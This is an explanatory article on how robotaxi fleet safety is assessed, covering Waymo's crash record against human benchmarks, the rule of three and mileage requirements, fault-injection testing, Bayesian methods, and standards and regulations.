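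Taking cars off the road during an emergency is harder than cancelling their next trips. On the night of the power cut, the city received most of its reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. The cars still had to cross dark junctions to reach depots, and some depots might have had no power. Ordering the cars to stop immediately would have created even more obstructions, so Waymo directed them to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves.

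Taking safe cars off the road also adds risk if people drive instead. The 4,000-car fleet drives about 548,000 miles a day. At the US average, human drivers would cause about 0.0066 deaths over that distance, while a fleet ten times as safe would cause 0.0007. If human drivers took over every mile, each day of grounding would add about 0.006 expected deaths. The actual increase would be smaller, because human drivers would not need to replace the trips the cars make empty.

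On these figures, a defect would have to make the fleet about ten times as dangerous before a full grounding saved lives on average. But in the first hours after a serious failure, the operator may not know how dangerous the defect is. Grounding the fleet for a day while engineers find out does much less harm than letting a fault kill several people. Once they know which conditions trigger the fault, a narrower restriction, such as keeping off freeways, is usually better.

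### Keeping one fault from reaching every car

**Staged updates.** An operator can install new software on a few cars before the rest. If an update causes one crash per 100,000 miles, the whole fleet would have five or six crashes on the first day. Forty cars would have about one crash every 18 days, and the operator could stop the update before it reached the other cars. But if the update causes one crash per 10 million miles, the 40 cars would take about five years to have one. Staging therefore catches frequent errors, but only if the test cars meet the conditions that trigger them, so a test in dry Phoenix would miss a problem with San Francisco fog.

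Delaying an update that fixes a serious error is also dangerous. The operator can deal with this by restricting all the cars at once and lifting the restriction in stages, as Waymo did on freeways in the summer. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that Phoenix came first and three other areas would follow.

If the fleet's 4,000 cars are split evenly among four unrelated batches of hubs, a flaw in one batch affects only 1,000 cars. The expected number of bad hubs may stay the same, because each of the four batches could have a flaw. In the earlier example with one shared fault, splitting the fleet into four independent groups would mean that 1,000 cars stop every 1,000 years, instead of 4,000 cars every 4,000 years. Spreading each batch across several cities would also keep one flaw from stopping most of a city's cars. Batches from different suppliers can still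 share a flaw if the suppliers all buy the same flawed steel. Mixing batches also complicates maintenance and makes a mechanic more likely to fit the wrong part.

**Local fallback.** A car should be able to leave the traffic lane without help from a server or a remote worker. According to 凤凰网, a draft compulsory Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would require this when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. After the December power cut, Waymo added a way to tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars don't need to send a query about each dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is useful, but the message still has to reach the cars. A car that has met several dark signals in a row could also infer an outage.

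Relying less on remote staff means accepting some mistakes that they would have caught. If a car wrongly crossed a dark junction once in every million attempts made without remote confirmation, 7,000 such attempts would carry a 0.7% chance of an error. The operator has to weigh that risk against the harm from hundreds of cars waiting in the road.

**Limits on cars per area.** *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports a proposal by an Uber and Lyft driver that California cap self-driving cars at 5% of its ride-hailing vehicles. A statewide cap would not prevent hundreds of self-driving cars from gathering in one neighbourhood. A local limit based on how fast crews can clear stalled cars from the streets would make more sense.

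Suppose a city has ten crews that can each remove two cars an hour, and it wants the streets clear within two hours. The crews can then remove 40 cars. In December, people retrieved about 8 cars for every 100 in the affected area, if each of the 63 retrievals involved a different car. At that rate, the crews could support a fleet of about 530 cars in the area. If a shared fault left every car unable to move, they could support only 40. Better local fallback would therefore let a city safely accept many more cars.

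San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises with the companies. Its mayor also wants operators to prove that they can remove disabled cars quickly and cope with unusually heavy traffic, according to EVwire. Such tests need to include all the companies in a city at once, because San Francisco expects several more companies to start operating, and their cars could all depend on the same phone network and get stuck behind one another.

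## What road mileage can show

The most direct evidence of a fleet's safety is how far it has driven and how many people it has hurt. Robotaxis have now driven far enough for a good comparison of their injury rate with that of human drivers. Comparing death rates takes much more driving, and many mechanical faults are too rare to measure from road mileage alone.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile on average, and each death is a separate chance event. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is then

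P = e^(−r × n)

where e is about 2.718. P falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, a true rate above 3/n would have made that record less than 5% likely. This gives the 95% upper limit of 3/n, used earlier for single-vehicle crashes. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. The true rate may be far below the limit.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet, which drives 50 million miles a quarter, would need about 16 months.

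The benchmark changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would lower the requirement to 224 million miles. At the 2024 rate of 1.20, the requirement would be 250 million miles.

Proving that a fleet meets a stricter limit takes longer. The EU's indicative figure is equivalent to one death per 300 million miles for a fleet that averages 30 mph, so the operator would need 900 million miles without a death, which would take the 4,000-car fleet four and a half years. A fleet that only just met the limit would have a 5% chance of passing this test. Even a fleet with one death per 1.3 billion miles would fail half the time.

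### When deaths occur

Each death raises the upper limit, so the fleet has to drive further to prove the same rate.

| Deaths so far | 95% upper limit | Miles needed to show at most one death per 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 900 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.4 billion |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1.9 billion |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 3.2 billion |

The operator has to set the distance beforehand. If it checks the results every month and stops as soon as it passes, it gets many chances to pass by luck.

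Measuring the death rate precisely takes even more driving. With x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with the 2013 human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

Proving an improvement is hardest when the improvement is small. If r₀ is the human rate and r₁ the fleet's true rate, the distance needed is

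n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if the fleet really is safer. Showing that a fleet has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 cuts this to 5 billion, but the test would then miss the improvement half the time. With both values included, detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

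Large improvements are much easier to prove. If a fleet's death rate were 80% below the 2013 human rate, the limits in the table imply an 87% chance of proving it safer within about 580 million miles.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list accepted RAND's conclusion but questioned the assumption of only 100 cars. Waymo's planned 20,000 cars could drive a billion miles a year, so the 11 billion miles would take 11 years. By then the company would probably have replaced both the cars and their software.

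Injuries are far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than that.

### Waymo's record

The counts below cover Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 and follow from the percentages and differences that it publishes.

| Outcome | Expected from human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
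|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Three is a small number, so chance alone could have made it noticeably higher or lower. Allowing for that, the true reduction in serious-injury crashes is probably between 85% and 99%.

Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, so this type now makes up nearly half of the total. IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. One would expect this pattern as driving software matures, because a car has little control over the driver behind it.

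Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo has no suitable mileage data to adjust for the time of day, and its present cities have little snow.

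Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, but Waymo must report any crash with an alleged injury. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. To correct for this, the police figure is divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without the correction, the overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for individual cities. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so it may be understating its advantage in those categories.

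The comparison includes only vehicles that made physical contact in the crash. If a driver swerves around a stranded robotaxi and hits a third car, the crash doesn't count against the robotaxi. The human benchmark has the same gap, but it matters more for a fleet whose cars tend to stop in traffic when they have a fault.

Waymo's researchers have also published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed the first 56.7 million miles. They found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than for human drivers, with an uncertainty range of 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types.

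### Deaths

Waymo counts deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category. It does not publish them separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. The category contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, unless Waymo left out a fatal crash because it could not obtain the police report.

If no crashes were fatal, the upper limit would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. One fatal crash would raise it to 1.7, and three would raise it to 2.9. The US average is 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that the fleet has fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely but doesn't prove it.

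Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are evidence about the software's driving decisions but not about mechanical faults.

### Independent checks and criticism

The IIHS study covered 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles, and counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The table lists the study's results, as given in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), alongside Waymo's own figures for injury crashes.

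| City | Waymo: injury crashes | IIHS: police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| All cities studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

IIHS attributes the Austin result to a small sample. The gap in San Francisco may come from the human data. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that Californian police data leave out many crashes that damage only property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. For injury crashes, where the data are better, IIHS found an overall reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

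Insurance claims are another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The two injury claims are 92% fewer than expected for human drivers, but with so few claims the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. The insurers' association NAMIC wants data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before insurers rate automated miles differently, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026).

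Quartz also reports criticisms that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance, that the data include few severe crashes, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that its crash counts come from reports required by federal rules, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. This is a good answer for the crash counts, but the mileage figures still come from the company.

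Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure, but this can't explain most of the reduction. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

Streetsblog (2026) also objects that the average human driver is too low a standard, but this concerns the choice of threshold more than the accuracy of the record.

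### Other operators

Crash rates are much harder to calculate for other companies because the crash reports that operators file with NHTSA don't include mileage. IIHS argues that the country's patchwork of data makes accurate comparisons difficult, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). IIHS's method of classifying crash descriptions by hand will not keep up as fleets grow.

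Cruise's cars had driven little more than five million miles without a driver when one dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Even with no deaths, that distance gives an upper limit on the death rate of about 60 per 100 million miles, fifty times the national average. Cruise could have compared its injury rate with that of human drivers, but it had almost no statistical evidence about its death rate.

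The large Chinese fleets could produce better evidence. If Pony.ai's 2,768 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 138 million miles a year, roughly half of Waymo's total to date. To use that evidence, outsiders would need the company's mileage, its crash counts and a benchmark for human drivers on the same streets. Waymo's results don't show how safe Pony.ai's fleet is, because Pony.ai uses different cars and software.

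### Rare faults and older cars

An excellent overall record can hide a serious mechanical problem. If faults in Waymo's own cars caused injury crashes as often as faults in ordinary cars do, they would account for about 11 of the 183. If that number doubled, the total would rise to 194. Chance typically moves a count of that size by 13 or 14, so nobody would notice the increase by looking at the total. Software improvements over the same period could also cancel it out.

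Road mileage is even less useful for testing the strictest hardware targets. The ISO 26262 target for class D is no more than one violation of a safety goal in 100 million hours. To show that its cars meet this target, the operator would need 300 million hours of driving without a violation. At 30 mph, that is 9 billion miles, or 45 years of driving for the 4,000-car fleet.

Minor crashes might provide more data, but federal rules have required fewer reports of them since June 2025. According to Waymo's release notes, companies must now report a crash without injuries if it causes more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, they must report it only if it involves a single vehicle or if the automated car hit something. The data may therefore leave out a stranded car that another driver bumps gently from behind, though they still include a car that breaks down and scrapes a wall.

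The rule of three also assumes that the rate stays constant and that events are independent. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 relies on the same assumptions to convert an acceptance criterion into a test distance. But the rate doesn't stay constant as cars age. Waymo drove about 100 million of its 271.3 million miles in the first half of 2026, and many of its cars are new. If 5% of the miles came from cars with more than 100,000 miles on the odometer, those cars would have driven 13.6 million miles. If they had no events over that distance, the upper limit on their event rate would be twenty times as high as the limit for a whole fleet with no events.

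Miles driven under shared conditions are not independent, which breaks the second assumption. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how confidence changes when tests are not independent. For example, if a city has one sudden freeze every three years, a fleet of 4,000 cars there drives 600 million miles for each freeze, and those miles include only one trial of how the cars cope with ice.

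### New cities

Jang studied how much Waymo's experience in one city reveals about another, using 648 reported crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. Rates ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. Part of such a difference is chance, so insurers combine a city's own rate with the average of all cities. The weight on the city's own rate is

Z = w / (w + K)

where w is the distance driven there and K is the distance at which the two count equally. Phoenix gets a weight of 0.46 and Austin 0.12, which implies that K is about 56 million miles. Few cities will have that much driving soon after a launch.

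Jang used similarity to existing cities to estimate the crash rate in cities where Waymo had no usable record. The 95% range was 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The width of these ranges is more informative than the central estimates, which were about 1 or lower and look optimistic given that every existing city had at least 2.9. The central estimates may be low because most of the recorded crashes came from one software version, and the forecast doesn't fully carry over that version's higher rate.

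### Old miles after a change

Waymo combines all its software and hardware versions in one record because splitting it would leave too few crashes in each part. The combined record is reasonable for measuring the company's effect on road safety so far, but less suitable for deciding whether next month's cars are safe.

How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what has changed. A software update barely changes the number of burst tyres per mile, but it may change how many burst tyres lead to a crash. A new vehicle may change both, even with the same software, because it has different tyres and handles differently.

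An analyst using Bayesian statistics starts with a degree of confidence that the fleet is safe, based on its design and earlier tests, and updates it as the cars drive. This starting confidence is hard to choose, because an optimistic analyst can set it so high that it largely determines the result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst states only what the evidence supports, and the method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that.

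Suppose the limit is one death per 300 million miles, and engineers are 90% confident beforehand that the true rate is no more than one per 3 billion. The least favourable assumption is that the other 10% lies just above the limit, where a bad fleet is hardest to tell from a good one. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the fleet meets the limit is

C = 0.9g / (0.9g + 0.1b)

where g is the probability of a clean record at one death per 3 billion miles, and b is the same probability at one per 300 million. C reaches 95% after 249 million miles. The result depends heavily on the starting confidence:

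| Confidence before driving | Death-free miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 249 million |
| 80% | 519 million |
| 50% | 981 million |

Good prior evidence can therefore remove hundreds of millions of miles from the 900 million required by the rule of three, but weak prior evidence removes none. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to records that include failures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that the analyst can also set a minimum failure rate, because mechanical parts will sometimes fail however good the software is.

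*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the approach to a system that moves to new conditions. In its example, adverse scenarios are rarer in the new conditions (9% instead of 14%), which supports 90% confidence that the move makes the system no less safe. With that confidence, a thousand old scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 new ones. The benefit also levels off. With 200 new scenarios, adding the thousand old ones raises confidence only from 84% to 90%.

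The benefit of driving more miles in an old vehicle levels off because those miles can't rule out a flaw that the switch to a new vehicle introduces. Suppose a new vehicle has a 10% chance of a design error that causes one death per 30 million miles, and that without the error it would have one per 300 million. More driving in the old vehicle doesn't reduce that 10%. The new vehicle would have to drive about 80 million miles without a death to reduce that chance to 1%.

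An operator could introduce the new vehicles in stages, as it can with software updates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research that links each stage to a cautious prediction of how long the cars will run without a failure. Even then, the fleet has to cover the 80 million miles. If the design error existed, there would be a 93% chance of at least one death before the fleet completed that distance.

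## Building the case from tests, simulation and monitoring

An operator that can't learn enough from mileage can test each part and each response to a fault separately, then calculate the risk of the whole car. In BMW's example of three sensors that vote on when to brake, 1,000 encounters supported an estimate of 1.1 failures per 100,000 encounters. Testing the whole system instead would have taken about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate.

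Testing sensors separately requires less driving because their failure probabilities can be multiplied if they fail independently. If two independent sensors each miss one pedestrian in 500, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in 250,000 encounters. A thousand encounters are enough to roughly estimate each sensor's miss rate, but would almost certainly not include a case of both sensors missing the same pedestrian. Werling and colleagues contrast this approach with the "approval trap", in which a company builds the car first and then needs a large fleet and many years of driving to show that it is safe.

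### Do the parts fail independently?

The same 1,000 encounters can't show that the sensors fail independently. Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 double misses per 1,000 encounters, about 270 times the calculated figure. Confirming the calculated figure directly would take about 270,000 encounters without a double miss, and the calculation was meant to avoid that kind of testing.

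Engineers therefore have to look for causes that the sensors share. Suppose that 5% of encounters happen in heavy rain, and that each sensor misses 2% of pedestrians in heavy rain and 0.1% in other weather. Overall, each sensor misses about one pedestrian in 500, and the independence formula gives 1.1 failures per 100,000 encounters, as in BMW's example. Calculating the failure rate separately for each kind of weather gives an overall rate of 6.2 per 100,000, with nearly all the failures in rain. This is more than five times the formula's result, even though the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather.

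To find such shared causes, BMW's engineers run experiments on a test track. Werling and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on how far away a sensor detects another car. In 100 runs that changed one factor at a time, only the other car's sideways position and the speed of the approaching car seemed to matter. In 96 runs that covered all 16 combinations of four factors, the other car's angle mattered too. The first set had tested the angle only at low speed, where it made no difference. Engineers who tested burst tyres one factor at a time could similarly miss a danger that appears only on a wet bend at high speed.

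The cause of a fault can also weaken the car's response to it. In another of BMW's examples, a car detects that its steering control has failed and brakes to a stop. If a slippery road disturbed the steering, it also lengthens the stopping distance, so the car may hit something even though it followed its safety plan.

### Following one steering fault through the procedure

If one of a robotaxi's two steering motors fails while the car is moving, the second should take over, keep the car in its lane and steer it to a safe stop. Engineers estimate the remaining risk in six steps.

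They begin by listing the ways in which the steering can fail. A motor may lose power or seize, a sensor may report the wrong angle, or water may enter a connector. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, a 2025 paper, describes a way to automate part of this work. It used language models to write fault tests from a vehicle's safety requirements, then ran the tests in real time on a hardware rig. The generated tests scored 97.5% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong items. But a tool that works from written requirements may miss faults that the requirements don't cover.

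The second step is to estimate how often the fault occurs. BMW's method adds one to the number of failures and divides by the hours of testing, so a test with no failures doesn't produce a rate of zero. To support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the steering units would have to run for 100,000 hours without a motor failure. A hundred units running day and night on test benches would reach that total in six weeks. The benches may not reproduce potholes, road salt or years of wear, so the operator should update the estimate from its workshop records. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, the 4,000-car fleet would have about 67 steering-motor faults a year.

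Next, the engineers cause the fault on purpose. Each place to do this has its own strengths:

| Place | What it tests well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of combinations of speed, load, bend and road surface | Effects absent from the model, such as play in a worn joint |
| Hardware rig | Whether the real controllers detect the fault and switch over in time | How real tyres behave on a real road |
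| Test track | The complete car, including its tyres and suspension | Dense traffic and weather that staff can't create |

*FaultGene* (2026) describes a rig that delays sensor data, imitates misaligned sensors, and flips individual bits in the processors. The tests run in a closed loop, so an error can change how the simulated car drives and therefore what its sensors detect next. The rig suits electronic faults, but a seized steering motor also changes the forces on the wheels, so engineers need a good mechanical model or a real car as well.

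In the fourth step, they measure how often the response is unsafe. They have to define "unsafe" beforehand, for example as crossing a lane line or braking harder than 4 m/s². If none of 3,000 trials produces an unsafe response, the rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. A test that allows one unsafe response needs about 4,700 trials to reach the same limit.

The trials must represent the cars' driving conditions. BMW draws the conditions for its track tests at random from distributions based on customers' driving. If wet bends make up 2% of driving, 3,000 random trials include only about 60 of them. Even if all 60 succeed, they show only that the response fails on fewer than 5% of wet bends. Another 600 flawless trials on wet bends would lower that limit to below 0.5%. Engineers must then give wet bends their true weight of 2% when they calculate the overall rate,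 or the extra trials will distort it.

The fifth step is to simulate the surrounding traffic. Engineers place the failing car among vehicles with different gaps, speeds and reaction times, and use injury statistics to estimate the harm from each collision. They can also include the benefit of shared sensor data, which LaChapelle, Humphreys and colleagues (2020), in *Automotive Collision Risk Estimation Under Cooperative Sensing*, estimated for two cars at a junction. Suppose that 10% of unsafe responses end in a death. The risk from this fault is then at most

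10⁻⁵ faults per hour × 10⁻³ unsafe responses per fault × 0.1 deaths per unsafe response = 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour.

That is 1% of a budget of 10⁻⁷, or about one death every 150 years in the 4,000-car fleet.

Confidence in this result is lower than confidence in its separate parts. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the chances of error add up when engineers multiply two separately tested limits. If the limits on the fault rate and the rate of unsafe responses each have 95% confidence, their product is guaranteed only 90% confidence. Engineers could guarantee 95% by requiring 97.5% for each limit, which raises the number of flawless trials from 3,000 to about 3,700. The 10% chance of a death is also uncertain, and here it is only an assumption.

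### Adding up the risks and testing the assumptions

Finally, the engineers add this result to the risks from all the other faults. A hundred faults with the same risk would use up the entire budget. Adding a hundred upper limits probably overstates the total, because the true rates are unlikely to all be at their limits. BMW's method uses average estimates instead. For 3,000 trials without an unsafe response, the average estimate is about 1 in 3,000, a third of the upper limit.

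The engineers then change the assumptions to see which ones matter most:

| Assumption changed | Deaths per hour | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁹ | 1% |
| The motors fail twice as often | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2% |
| Every unsafe response kills someone | 10⁻⁸ | 10% |
| 1% of faults disable both motors | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 11% |
| 10% of faults disable both motors | 10⁻⁷ | About 100% |

The last two rows assume that losing both motors always leads to an unsafe response. The 3,000 trials can't reveal the risk of losing both, because the engineers disabled only one motor at a time. To assess that risk, they would have to inspect the shared wiring, software and power supply, and run separate tests in which a single cause, such as a wet connector, affects both motors.

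BMW's framework also uses this kind of analysis to guide the design. Werling and colleagues simulated 100,000 encounters with a partly blocked lane, the hazard described earlier. The estimated rate of severe or fatal injuries was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all hazards in their traffic-jam example. The car's speed affected this rate the most, while more accurate braking would have reduced it only a little. They therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane. They rejected a shorter delay before braking because it would have caused more false alarms.

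The result of a sensitivity analysis can also depend on its assumptions. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, modelled a car that switches at random between situations such as fast driving and braking at a junction. They found that the failure rate of the software that chooses the car's response dominated the accident risk, while a tenfold change in how often the car overlooked a hazard made almost no difference. But they assumed that the car always notices an overlooked hazard after a short delay and can't crash in the meantime. Without that assumption, perception could matter much more.

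### When is a simulator good enough?

A simulator can run 3,000 trials overnight, but an error in its tyre model affects all of them. Betschinske and colleagues point out that models of sensors, vehicles and their surroundings are not yet accurate enough to replace road tests completely, and that small errors can grow as they pass through a simulation.

BMW checks its simulations by repeating a selection of runs with the real vehicle. It makes sense to choose runs close to the safety limit, because a close match there is stronger evidence than a close match on easy runs. Suppose a car has 80 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane, and the simulated drift after a burst tyre is sometimes wrong by 15 centimetres. That error doesn't matter if the predicted drift is 20 centimetres, but if it is 70, the real car could leave its lane.

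The simulator also has to be accurate between the conditions that engineers have checked. A car that copes with a burst tyre at 80 and 100 km/h won't necessarily cope at 90. Betschinske and colleagues cite research showing that results don't always change smoothly as conditions change. For example, a small increase in speed or steering angle might pull the damaged tyre off its rim and change how the car moves.

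After a software update, engineers can replay recorded sensor data to examine how the new version interprets it. But if the company moves the sensors to a new vehicle, their position and vibration change, so the old recordings may no longer represent what the sensors would record. Werling and colleagues also advise keeping the final validation data away from developers, who might otherwise tune the system to pass that test.

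### Cheaper estimates of the remaining risk

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing. The procedure above already uses some of them, such as multiplying the failure rates of independent parts. The table lists the main alternatives.

| Method | How it saves testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme value analysis | Uses near misses to estimate how often crashes occur | The result depends on how the analyst measures a near miss |
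| Sequential testing | Allows a test to continue after a failure instead of starting again | Badly chosen settings can let an unsafe system pass too often |
| Bayesian statistics | Counts experience with earlier systems | A small design change can make that experience misleading |
| Demanding routes | Produces more problems per mile | Nobody has shown how to convert the results to ordinary driving |
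| Reused recordings | Avoids driving the same distance again | No published method shows that they suit new sensors |
| Scenario tests | Create rare situations on demand | There is no agreed point at which the tests cover enough |

Extreme value analysis is appealing for mechanical faults because each trial provides a measurement as well as a pass or fail. As a simplified example, suppose a car drifts 30 centimetres on average after a burst tyre, with a standard deviation of 12 centimetres. If the drift follows a normal distribution, it exceeds 80 centimetres about once in 65,000 bursts. A few hundred trials could support this estimate even if no car left its lane. But if the tyre occasionally comes off the rim, the drift in those cases follows a different distribution, and the estimate could be far too low.

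A company can also reduce the testing it needs by accepting a lower confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level and that its worked example uses 67%. Raising this to 95% takes 2.7 times as many miles, and raising it to 99% takes about 4.2 times as many. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without its confidence level.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten methods is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that none can completely replace road testing. Their main example was an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason, a failure engineers can't trigger as easily as a mechanical fault. The case for testing in stages is stronger for a steering motor, because engineers can disable it whenever they want and count its failures in workshop records. Engineers still need road driving to discover faults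 and conditions they haven't thought of.

### What the standards ask for

Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer specifies the system, identifies hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and looks for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. If the risk is too high, it changes the design and starts again. Otherwise, it tests the system in known dangerous scenarios, searches for unknown ones, reviews the evidence and decides whether to release the system. After release, it must monitor the cars and check whether its earlier risk estimate was accurate. The standard doesn't cover broken parts, so a manufacturer can follow every step and still know little about faults in its steering motors.

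ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. According to a draft of the specification quoted by Betschinske and colleagues, the amount of test driving appropriate for level 3 systems, in which a person must take over when asked, is similar to that for existing driver assistance. That amount may be practical, but it can't by itself show that a driverless car meets a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

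UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance. It lists many topics the case has to address, and requires independent assessment and continued measurement after release. It doesn't prescribe a maximum death rate or a fixed set of road tests. Its whole-life coverage makes it a better fit for mechanical faults than ISO 21448, but it leaves more to the judgement of the manufacturer and the assessor.

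The new UN rules (UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26) take a similar approach. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that they must show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. China is preparing national rules with more detailed requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

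Regulators are still working out how to apply the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the first international workshop on applying them took place on 15 October 2026. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

### How safety cases fail

A safety case can fail even if every test result in it is correct. Waymo's evidence about dark traffic lights came from smaller outages than the San Francisco power cut, and Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian even though none of its parts had failed. More trials of expected situations would not have exposed either problem.

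Repeating a test until the system passes can also give a misleading result. A system exactly at the risk limit has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 95% confidence. If the company makes an irrelevant change after each failure and retests, the system's chance of passing within three attempts is 14%. The safety case should therefore report every attempt and explain what the company changed between them.

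Precise hardware figures can also hide uncertainty about software. Werling and colleagues say there is no widely accepted way to measure software reliability statistically, so BMW relies on development methods that have worked in earlier projects. In the steering example, 3,000 successful trials are little evidence against a programming error that appears only when the motor fails during a computer restart. Engineers have to look for such an error by reviewing the switching logic and testing unusual timings.

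An assumption that looks cautious may not be. For example, an analyst might assume that a car always stops after a steering fault, but on a motorway without a shoulder, stopping can add more risk than it removes. Werling and colleagues recommend simplifying with cautious assumptions and then examining the ones that affect the result most. They also report that risk estimates usually fell during development but sometimes rose when better data replaced an assumption. A company with a fixed launch date may be tempted to ignore data that raises its estimate.

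### What outsiders can check

Outside reviewers can catch some of these mistakes if they have access to the evidence. Under the UN Regulation, a government approval authority reviews the safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The outside checks described so far covered narrower questions. IIHS compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, which tests the outcome but not the argument about rare faults. The investigators Cruise hired examined one collision and the company's response to it. BMW's framework supported regulatory approval of its traffic-jam system, which is not driverless.

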